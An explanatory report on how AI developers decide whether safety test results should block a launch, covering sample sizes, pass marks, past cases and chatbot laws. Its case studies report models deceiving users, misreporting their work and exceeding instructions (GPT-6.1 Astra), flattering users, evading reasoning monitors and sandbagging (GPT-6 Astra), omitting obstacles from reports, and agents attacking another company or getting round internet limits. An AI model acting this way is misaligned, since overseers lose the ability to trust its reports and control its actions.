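Severity weights reduce this problem, but somebody has to choose them. Suppose that self-harm intent, self-harm instructions, violent wrongdoing and sexual content involving minors each count five times as much as each of the other nine categories. The weighted failure rate then falls from 20.1% for the old model to 10.8% for the new one, which would fail a 10% limit but pass a 15% limit. Weighting whole categories is also crude, since a farewell note for a user who is about to die counts the same as a minor breach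 of the self-harm policy. Scoring the severity of each response would be better, but the published results don't include those scores.

Experts with a veto can consider what the scores leave out. A psychologist could read the failed conversations and object to a model that scores 0.93 because the other 7% includes something appalling. Mental health experts helped OpenAI improve the model for its October update, but the company doesn't say they had the power to stop its release. Outsiders also can't easily check a veto, because they can't tell whether nobody objected or managers overruled those who did.

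### How many conversations would settle the matter?

Allowing drops that could be due to chance seems a sensible compromise, but its strictness depends on the size of the test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from p₁ to p₂, with a 5% false alarm rate, a developer needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent conversations for each model. For the drop in extremism from 0.933 to 0.925, n is about 16,000. OpenAI's extremism set in 2026 probably had 53.

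A developer can reduce this number by running both models on the same conversations, because then only the conversations where the two models get different labels count as evidence. Two unrelated models with these scores would get different labels on about 13% of the conversations. If the models being compared differed on only 4%, about 4,900 conversations would be enough, which is still far more than a set of difficult, hand-checked cases is likely to contain.

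With a small test set, the rule allows the new model to be much worse than the old one. If the old model fails 8 of 120 conversations, the new one has to fail about 18 before the difference reaches two standard errors. The failure rate could more than double and the developer could still report no significant regression. A developer that wanted to pass could also test fewer conversations, since a smaller sample makes a regression harder to detect.

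The more categories a developer tests, the more likely it is to stop a launch by mistake. Suppose a model is exactly as safe as its predecessor, and the developer stops the launch whenever the score drops by more than 1.96 standard errors in any of thirteen independent categories. The developer will then stop the launch about 28% of the time. A stricter test in each category reduces these false alarms but misses more real regressions.

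Medical researchers reverse the burden of proof in non-inferiority trials. They must show that the new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance, so an inconclusive result counts as a failure. A developer could apply the same rule to a new model, with a margin of two percentage points, and would then gain nothing by testing less. If the current model scores 0.93 and the candidate is exactly as safe, the developer would need about 2,600 independent conversations per model for an 80% chance of passing.

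The October update would have failed that test on extremism if the set had 120 conversations. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 7.3 points to a gain of 5.7, so a loss of more than two points is quite possible. OpenAI would have needed more evidence, or a good reason to make an exception, even though the result doesn't show that the new model is worse.

A developer could also set a limit on how often the model fails in ordinary use. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with its harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs. The model would have passed a limit of 50, but after its release Williams and colleagues found about 63 per 100,000. Their typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a developer would need a forecast below about 33 to allow for an error of that size and stay under 50. Rare, very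 large errors could still put the actual rate over the limit.

### An outside standard: AILuminate

The pass mark can come from outside the company that wants to launch. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, grades chatbots with a test called AILuminate. Version 1.0, from December 2024, covers twelve kinds of hazard, including violent crime, hate, and suicide and self-harm. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts private so that developers can't train on them.

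| Grade | Share of responses that violate the policy |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference system's share |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times the reference |
| Fair | Between one and a half and three times the reference |
| Poor | More than three times the reference |

The top grade requires a fixed minimum of 99.9%, while the other grades depend on a comparison with a reference system that MLCommons built from freely available models. The comparison partly solves the problem of where to set the minimum, because even a reader who has never seen the prompts can understand what a grade of "good" means. However, a system can get a good grade because the reference system is weak.

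AILuminate's scale can't be applied directly to OpenAI's benchmarks, because AILuminate's prompts are single messages and OpenAI's are mostly long conversations that earlier models handled badly. No October score comes near 99.9%. The relative grades are easier to transfer. If the August version of GPT-5 were the reference, the October version's average failure rate would be 0.48 times the reference rate, just low enough for "very good". It would get this grade despite its lower score on extremism, because the grade averages over the categories.

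A good AILuminate grade is weak evidence of how a model responds to a user whose suicidal intent emerges over twenty messages. A developer could reasonably require a grade of at least "good" before launch, but it would also need its own tests of long conversations.

Other outside grades assess companies instead of models. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives developers letter grades in six domains, including risk assessment and governance. Anthropic came first overall, OpenAI led on risk assessment, and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. Such an index may help readers decide which company's promises to trust, but it can't show whether a candidate model responds well enough to a suicidal user.

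### Should developers publish fixed thresholds?

The main argument for a fixed public threshold is that a launch team will find it hardest to be strict when it most wants to launch. In 2025, Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, had criticised the thin safety documentation for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as part of a "race to the bottom" as companies rush out their models. He wasn't proposing a threshold, but the pressure to release quickly affects launch decisions as well as documentation. Suppose a team finds that its model's score on self-harm tests has dropped three points a week before the announced release date. The team can decide that the drop is within normal variation, unless a published rule forces it to either delay or openly break a promise.

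A published threshold also lets outsiders check results against it. In a review of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card, the commentator thezvi notes that readers often cannot tell whether a score is good, especially when changes in method rule out comparison with older cards. He suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic run their tests on each other's models. This would show what score a competitor can achieve, though not what score a developer should require.

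The threshold is of little use to outsiders if the developer doesn't publish the result. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Fortune pointed out that nobody outside the company could then know whether GPT-4.1 exceeded the limits OpenAI had applied to the less capable GPT-4o.

xAI's experience supports both sides. Because the company had published its limit of 1 in 20, anyone can see that the limit is gone from the current framework. But it lasted only six months after the December update, and a promise that a company can rewrite before the next launch does not bind it very tightly.

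One argument against fixed numbers is that the tests keep changing. If the minimum score for emotional reliance had been 0.6, the August version of GPT-5 would have failed with the score in OpenAI's October card (0.507) and passed with the one in the November card (0.688).

A fixed minimum score also gives the developer an incentive to make the test easier, and the developer has many ways to do so because it writes the conversations, the policy and the grader's instructions. Even an honest developer would be discouraged from looking for failures, because every difficult case that OpenAI, for example, added to its benchmarks would make its next launch harder.

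Delay can also do harm. For every 1,000 test conversations, the October update failed about 8 more on extremism than the old model and 653 fewer on mental health. Holding it back over extremism would have left people with delusions talking to the older, far less safe model. This argument applies mainly to updates that replace a worse model. It is much weaker for a new product, or for a more capable model offered alongside the old one, because waiting then doesn't keep anyone on a less safe model.

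Discretion lets the developer handle all these cases, and disregard a bad score when the flagged responses are grader errors or not egregious, as Google concluded that nearly all of them were for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* accepts that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" preserve flexibility, but warns that they may limit accountability to outsiders. Google's review, for example, may be entirely correct, but the people who decided that the failures were not egregious work for the company that wanted to release the model, and the responses they read are not public.

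Most of these objections apply to a fixed score, and a developer could avoid them by committing to a rule for comparing models instead. Before testing, it could announce that it will run the candidate and the current model on the same conversations with the same grader, and that the candidate must be no more than two points worse in any category. The rule would still work if the test changed, because both models would take the new version, and the developer could add hard cases without being penalised for it. The rule also compares the candidate with the model that people would otherwise be using.

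Under a purely relative rule, a developer could launch a model that scored 0.30 on mental health, because the August version scored 0.273. The rule would also allow a loss of two points at every release, or ten points over five releases. OpenAI's scores on violent illicit behaviour have fallen gradually in this way since GPT-5.2 Thinking. To prevent this, a developer could compare each candidate with the best earlier model as well as the latest, and set an absolute limit for the most serious failures, such as writing a farewell note for a user who has said he is about to die.

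The developer would still need to make exceptions, and it could publish its reasons. In October 2025, OpenAI could have written that it had too few conversations to rule out a regression on extremism, but was releasing the update anyway because of the gains for people in distress. That exception would have been easy to defend. A company would find it much harder to publicly justify worse results on self-harm with no comparable gain elsewhere.

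## Has a bad result ever stopped a launch?

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests showed that the model misreported its work and went beyond its instructions. This is the clearest public case of a bad test result stopping a launch. No developer appears to have said publicly that it held back a model because of its scores on self-harm or violence.

The table lists the main documented cases, including two in which the launch went ahead.

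| Date | Model or feature | Main concern | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | Suicide and emotional dependence, according to a later lawsuit | OpenAI launched it |
| April 2025 | Update to GPT-4o | Flattery, with risks to users' mental health | OpenAI launched it and withdrew it within days |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's open-weight model | Unspecified "high-risk areas" | OpenAI delayed it, then released it |
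| March 2026 | Adult mode for ChatGPT | Sexual content and vulnerable users, though OpenAI gave business reasons | OpenAI put it on hold |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Cyber capability and unauthorised actions | OpenAI delayed it, then released it |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and exceeding instructions | OpenAI shelved it |
| September 2026 | A Muse model from Meta | Safety and security, according to Meta | Meta said it had delayed it |

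### GPT-4o and the Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, four months after OpenAI launched GPT-4o, and died the following April. According to Hendrix's description of their complaint, his parents allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought the launch forward to beat Google's release of Gemini and personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. They also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned testing into about a week. The complaint cites an employee who told *The Washington Post* that OpenAI had arranged a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

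The newspaper's July 2024 report supports the claim of a hurried week. But the tests it described were for catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons, and would not have shown how GPT-4o responds to a suicidal teenager. OpenAI said at the time that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

The complaint therefore alleges that OpenAI never gave itself the chance to find a bad result on self-harm, not that it found one and ignored it. More time might have helped, since red-teamers can try long conversations that no standard test contains. But OpenAI did not have its tests for mental health and emotional reliance until after it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, so several more weeks with the tests it had in May 2024 could easily have produced the same reassuring scores.

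The family also points to evidence that OpenAI collected after the launch. Its systems allegedly flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April 2025, and ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16. If these figures are right, OpenAI's classifiers detected the danger for months while the chatbot kept replying to him. Such evidence comes too late for a launch review, but a company can use it to restrict or withdraw a released model.

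OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company attributes the harm to his improper use of the chatbot and cites its terms of service, which forbid users to ask for advice about suicide. OpenAI also says he told ChatGPT that he had first had suicidal thoughts at 11 and that people he had turned to for help had ignored him. The company says the complaint quotes his conversations selectively, but outsiders can't judge that claim because the court has the fuller logs under seal.

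The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the reply "disturbing" and said Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI programmed it to act. A court will have to decide how strong a legal defence the terms of service provide. But developers test models on conversations about suicide because they expect users to have them, so the argument is weak as an account of what OpenAI could foresee.

No court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI rushed its tests or whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Families and users filed seven similar suits in California in November 2025. Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the organisations that represent the Raines, announced three more on 16 October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

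Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes an April 2026 ruling in a related case. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions that she was spying on him. His estate sued in federal court, and hers sued in a California court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss the son's case because it overlapped with the mother's. Seeborg refused because a chatbot might have contributed to one death and not the other. His ruling lets both cases proceed but does not establish that any of the allegations are true. The California courts have consolidated the mother's case with a dozen others against OpenAI.

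### The update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025, two weeks after Adam Raine's death, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. A week later, OpenAI published its account of the update, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In this field, "sycophancy" means telling users what they want to hear.

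Before the launch, the update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, which compares users given the new version with users who still have the old one. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impression against the good results, and it decided to launch. It later called this the wrong decision. It changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

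A/B tests are bad at finding this fault because many people like flattery. A user who believes that strangers are sending him coded messages may well give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that agrees. OpenAI thinks it had made the same mistake in training, by adding a reward that was based on users' ratings and weakened the signals limiting sycophancy.

The numbers can also look good because people in crisis are a small minority. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. At that rate, a trial with 100,000 users would include about 150 such people. If all 150 went from approving of the chatbot to disapproving of it, the overall approval rate would fall by only 0.15 percentage points, and a slight rise among everyone else would hide the drop.

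OpenAI promised to start treating problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them exactly and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try new versions before launch.

These promises would have strengthened the uneasy testers' position in April 2025. They do not specify how much unease is enough to stop a launch, or who decides when testers and managers disagree.

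### The open-weight model and the adult mode

In July 2025, Altman postponed the release of OpenAI's open-weight model, a model whose parameters anyone can download and run. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) quotes him saying the company needed time "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas". He did not name the areas or report a bad result. It was the second delay that summer, and OpenAI released the model in August.

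Missing evidence was apparently enough reason to wait in this case. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o within about a day, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, and whoever runs it can remove its safeguards. Developers therefore need to test more before a release when they can do less about problems afterwards.

ChatGPT's adult mode is harder to classify. Altman announced it in October 2025 as a way for verified adults to generate erotica, and OpenAI planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. In March, a spokesperson said the company was postponing it to focus on "work that is a higher priority for more users right now", including the chatbot's intelligence and personality. The statement, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*, added that "getting the experience right will take more time". OpenAI then put the feature on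 hold indefinitely.

Thubron (2026), in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, reports that Ryan Beiermeister, then OpenAI's vice president of product policy, objected to the mode on safety grounds and that investors were worried too. OpenAI later fired her, citing an allegation of sex discrimination that she denies, and says her opposition played no part. Users of the rival chatbot Grok had also created undressed images of real people, some of them minors, which brought xAI threats of legal action and bans in some regions.

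OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages had also misidentified some adults as teenagers, according to Tom's Guide. That error would only annoy an adult who wanted erotica. An adult mode would make the opposite error much more serious, because a child mistaken for an adult could use it.

This evidence makes it plausible that risks to vulnerable users influenced the decision, but doesn't show that they caused it. OpenAI had scrapped its video app, Sora, less than a week before the indefinite hold and gave the same reason, a shift towards business products. No published test result links the hold to a safety failure, so the adult mode can't count as a launch that bad results stopped.

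### The delay to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra after testing what the model could do. On 7 August 2026, the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

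OpenAI described the evidence on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known software flaws. Because those flaws could have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke through the defences of both.

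This result was bad only because it made the model more dangerous to release. OpenAI could not fix it by training Astra to give better answers, so it strengthened the protections around the model and trained it to refuse more. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

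A second concern was that a model might attack someone without being asked, as other OpenAI agents had done to Hugging Face in July. Astra was not involved in that attack, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It kept larger training runs for future versions on hold longer, and restarted the biggest one on 28 August under new security requirements.

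The pause had a commercial cost. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced the pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures made a slowdown unnecessary, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, but its account doesn't give the original release date, so it's unclear how long the launch was delayed.

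OpenAI released Astra even though it did worse than Sol on another important safety measure. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is harder to monitor. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors that read its reasoning, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and could sometimes carry out certain sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI says that it had told the model to hide in these tests, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to every external use in which Astra works with tools, which takes considerable computing power.

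This reasoning is defensible, but it relies on the alignment tests to make up for weaker monitoring. A low rate of detected misbehaviour is also less reassuring if the model can sometimes hide what it is doing. The model was cleared for launch despite a regression that might have justified more delay under a stricter rule.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026. On 28 September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved it. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the new model deceived users more often than its predecessor and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking with the user first.

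Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on reporting its work. Neither the bar nor the results appear to be public, so readers can't tell how far short the model fell.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* adds that the model had improved on an earlier fault, a tendency to do too little work. This improvement may be connected to the safety failures. A model that tries harder to finish a task has more chances to exceed its instructions and, if it fails, more incentive to hide the failure. Jain described safety and alignment as involving "a trade-off", which fits this explanation, but OpenAI has not confirmed the connection.

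The news came at an awkward time for OpenAI, just before its annual developer conference and on the day Anthropic released a new model. But GPT-6 Astra was still on sale, so the company gave up an improvement rather than its main product. It also planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions.

The decision is consistent with what OpenAI promised after the sycophancy episode. OpenAI had listed deception among the faults that could block a launch, and nearly seventeen months later it withheld a model with that fault. But the faults mattered most for agents that act on a user's behalf, and neither finding concerned how GPT-6.1 would respond to a person in distress.

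OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI had paused this training in September, when an agent got round its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot.

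The replacement, GPT-6.2, did not clearly fix everything that had counted against GPT-6.1. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the system card's finding that the two new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 for a similar reporting fault. Without GPT-6.1's scores, nobody outside the company can tell whether the fault was much milder in GPT-6.2 or OpenAI decided to accept it this time.

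OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model were easier to jailbreak than before. In response, it adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests, which thezvi says only partly mitigated the problem. He argues that alignment is falling behind even when scores stay the same, because more capable models face harder situations and the tests become more misleading. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, so similar scores are weaker evidence of similar behaviour.

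Much less is known about Meta's case. In September 2026, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. "Safety" could refer to almost any harm discussed here, so his statement does not show that everyday harms caused the delay. He was also describing his own company's caution at a time when other developers were calling for a slower pace.

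### When does the evidence outweigh a release date?

OpenAI acted most readily on problems that it had measured. In April 2025, the warning about GPT-4o was an impression, while figures supported the launch. In 2026, the warnings about Astra and GPT-6.1 came from test results. A launch team can defend a delay more easily if it can point to a measured decline, so even a serious harm is less likely to delay a launch if there is no test for it. OpenAI had no tests for psychosis or emotional reliance when it launched GPT-4o and GPT-5.

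A written rule also helps. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required stronger safeguards once Astra reached the Critical level, so managers did not have to decide under pressure whether the finding mattered. OpenAI stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 without a published numerical threshold, but that decision depended on the judgement of people inside the company, who later released GPT-6.2 with a related weakness.

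What OpenAI stood to lose by waiting probably mattered too. It could shelve GPT-6.1 because it already had a strong model on the market, and it released a replacement seven weeks later. According to the Raine complaint, OpenAI was racing against Gemini when it launched GPT-4o. If that is right, a launch was hardest to delay when the new model mattered most to the company.

The Hugging Face attack had already harmed another company and drawn public attention when OpenAI slowed Astra, so the 2026 cases can't show whether OpenAI would have acted on the test results alone. The same is true of mental health, where OpenAI made its largest improvements after the Raine lawsuit and reports of other users in crisis.

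The public record is also a biased sample of launch decisions. A model that fails its self-harm tests will usually go back for more training, and the developer may release a better version a few weeks later without mentioning the first. Outsiders tend to learn of a stopped launch only if the company had already announced the model, an employee talks, or the company has to explain an incident. Fortune (2026) reports that another unreleased OpenAI model played a key role in the Hugging Face attack and that the company has since deactivated it. OpenAI has not published the model's name, and without the attack the public would probably not know it had existed.

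This bias can make developers seem to care less about everyday harms than they do. Suppose a company has stopped ten candidates over self-harm and four over cyber capability, and outsiders have a 5% chance of learning about each self-harm case and a 50% chance of learning about each cyber case. On average, they will hear of two cyber cases. The chance that they hear of no self-harm cases is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The absence of a public case is therefore weak evidence that self-harm results never stop a launch.

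Bad results that a company overruled are just as hard to find, and the company has more reason to keep them secret. Lawsuits such as the Raines' may reveal some, because courts can order companies to hand over internal test results and messages. Developers could provide better evidence by stating in each system card how many candidates they rejected and which tests those candidates failed.

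## Who outside the company checks, and what does the law require?

Anyone can test a chatbot once it is on sale, but testing it before release requires the developer's permission. Developers give early access mainly to evaluators who look for severe dangers, such as help with weapons or cyber attacks. From July 2027, California will require companies to assess the risks to children before launching a companion chatbot, though the law sets no minimum score for the chatbot to reach.

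### What outsiders can test

Before a release, outside testers see only what the developer gives them, for as long as the developer allows. Apollo Research had access to GPT-6 Astra for three days. SecureBio, which assesses whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster, tests pre-release versions in a setup as close as possible to what users will get, including the same tools and reasoning settings. If the developer trains the model further after the test, the findings may no longer apply.

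After a release, outsiders can run thousands of conversations through the API. But Anthropic advises evaluators against using API tests to make claims about a consumer chatbot, because the two may behave differently. This advice is hard to follow without the company's help, since companies don't build their apps for automated testing.

Some information stays inside the company unless the company publishes it or a court orders its release. This includes failure rates in private conversations, the scores of rejected candidate models, and the reasons managers gave for approving a launch. Researchers can partly replace the private conversations with public datasets such as WildChat, but they have no substitute for the rest.

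### Transluce's agreements with three developers

Transluce's study of simulated users in crisis is a good example of negotiated access because Transluce published a template of the legal agreements it signed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three companies let Transluce compare their apps with their APIs. OpenAI and Anthropic also shared patterns from real use, and Transluce released a privacy-preserving dataset on those patterns. Axios reports that Google also worked with Transluce to make the simulations more realistic, but Transluce credits only OpenAI and Anthropic with sharing usage data. The simulated users may therefore resemble people who talk to ChatGPT or Claude more than people who talk to Gemini.

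The study could not have stopped any of the launches, since all 77 model variants were already public. Only three of the eight developers it covered gave this special access, so its comparison of apps with APIs provides little evidence about the other five.

An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to be lenient, even if the company doesn't pay it. The most important terms in their agreement are those on publication. A company can reasonably ask to correct factual errors and remove private data before publication. If it could also block results it disliked, the public would see only the favourable ones.

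Transluce also published a disclosure that follows AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. It describes the conditions under which Transluce worked and how they may have affected its independence, access and the transparency of its results. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, says the standard's requirements include sufficient access and resources. SecureBio has published reports on its pre-release assessments separately from the developers, including one on GPT-5.5.

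AEF-1 applies to the evaluator's conduct, not the model's, so a model could do terribly in an evaluation that fully meets the standard. Disclosure under the standard helps readers decide how much to trust a result.

Evaluators also have to decide how much of a test to publish. In an article summarised by UK AISI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues that evaluators should state their purpose and methods clearly but withhold sensitive material, such as data on weapons and details of jailbreaks. Transluce published its transcripts. Developers can now train on them, so a future test will need new simulated users.

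### What governments test before release

The public record of government testing is mostly about severe capabilities. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links government evaluators from ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, has changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes the network's purpose as measuring and evaluating "advanced AI capabilities". The UK institute's tests of Astra fit that description because they used simulated cyber attacks.

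No government institute appears to have published a pre-release test of how a model responds to suicidal users or requests for incitement, though institutes may run such tests privately. The industry's own guidance also focuses on severe capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI companies, recommends outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm claims about critical safety capabilities and the protections against them.

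A practical reason for this focus is that government experts may have classified knowledge of weapons that a company lacks, whereas a company can hire psychologists to test for everyday harms. But the company's tests still wouldn't be independent, and that alone could be reason enough for a government institute to test for those harms too.

### Four questions about each law

The table shows how the main laws stood in December 2026.

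| Law | Requires testing before release? | Names a behaviour? | Sets a pass mark? | Provides for outside checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 (2025) | No | Suicide and self-harm content | No | No |
| New York's companion law (as enacted in 2025) | No | Failing to respond to suicidal users | No | No |
| California SB 1119 (2026) | Risk assessment, from July 2027 | Fourteen, all towards children | No | Audits, from 2029 for existing chatbots |
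| California SB 813 (2026) | No | No | No | Voluntary |
| California AB 1405 (2026) | No | No | No | Regulates the auditors |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Assessment of catastrophic risks | No everyday harms | No | Yearly audits, from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, for systemic risks | Broad propensities | No number | Yes, with exceptions |

#### Suicide protocols in California and New York

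California's SB 243 bars companies from operating companion chatbots without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts, and the company must publish the details (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025). People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

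The law defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. ChatGPT plausibly meets this definition, since people use it for far more than those purposes, but a company could dispute that in court.

SB 243 might not help the man who hints at suicide and asks for a letter to his sister. The duty to refer him begins when he "expresses" suicidal ideation, and he has said only that his family would manage better without him. The law also doesn't require anyone to test whether the protocol works.

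From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, but this number doesn't include people who needed a referral and didn't get one. An earlier version of the law, described in the California Legislature's *SB 243*, would have made companies report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself. It would also have required regular independent audits. The final law contains neither requirement.

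New York's law, in force since November 2025, similarly requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. As enacted, it doesn't require a test before release either.

#### California's law on children

SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") comes closest to requiring propensity evaluations for everyday harms. From July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot in California. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the assessment must summarise the results of "any evaluation" of each type of harm, explain the methods used, and name the experts who helped develop any new methods. The company must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds.

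The word "any" leaves some room for evasion, because a company with no test for emotional dependence could claim that it has no results to summarise. The duty to explain its methods weakens that argument. A company that relies only on public benchmarks must also justify that choice, which is sensible because developers can easily train on public tests.

Companies that let children use their chatbots must take reasonable measures against fourteen behaviours. These include encouraging self-harm, disordered eating, harm to others or emotional reliance, as well as simulating romantic interest and flattering the child excessively. Several match categories that OpenAI already tests. If a company can't or doesn't determine users' ages, it must apply the children's protections to everyone.

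The word "encouraging" fits older models' failures better than those of newer ones. In Transluce's simulations, newer models almost never endorsed suicide, but some still helped with farewell notes. Writing such a note for a 15-year-old is not obviously "encouraging" her to harm herself, and a chatbot that writes a speech for a boy who wants to incite a crowd may not be encouraging him to do anything. The required risk assessment is broader. It covers any reasonably foreseeable physical harm to the child, so it should at least address the farewell note.

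Companies with existing chatbots have until January 2029 to get an independent audit, and then need one every two years. They also need an audit before a substantial update if their own assessment shows an increased risk to children. This last rule could mean that an outsider reviews a bad test result before launch, but it also gives companies an incentive not to find one, because a weak test set, or one too small to detect a regression, would let them avoid the audit.

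The auditor examines the company's policies, controls and testing records, but does not have to run conversations with the chatbot. The full report stays confidential, but the company must publish a high-level summary. The June version of the bill, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), would have required annual audits and given qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data, but the final law drops both provisions.

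#### Rules for the auditors

California passed two other laws on auditing in September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to set up a system by 2028 for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) explicitly says that no developer has to hire one, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a voluntary framework. The audited company may pay its auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result.

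AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out audits that test compliance with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They may not accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would have extended that ban for 12 months after the audit, but the summary of the final law doesn't mention the extension. Without that extension, auditors who hope to join the company after the audit would still have a reason to be lenient.

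#### Illinois and the European Union

Illinois SB 315, signed in July 2026, goes further than the California and New York laws on advanced AI by requiring a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments before deploying a new model (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

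However, those assessments concern catastrophic risks. California's law on advanced AI, which the Illinois law draws on, defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to 100 suicides in 100 separate conversations, each case would fall far below those thresholds.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. One way to comply is to follow the Act's voluntary code of practice. The code treats a model's behavioural tendencies as a source of risk, but the risks it names are weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign it must also look for other systemic risks, and a chatbot that damaged the mental health of very many people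 could arguably count as one. The companies themselves decide how much risk is acceptable.

The code is stronger on outside access. It requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators and give them adequate access, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). This access can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with as few safeguards as possible. An outsider with all of this could use importance sampling to estimate how often rare failures occur.

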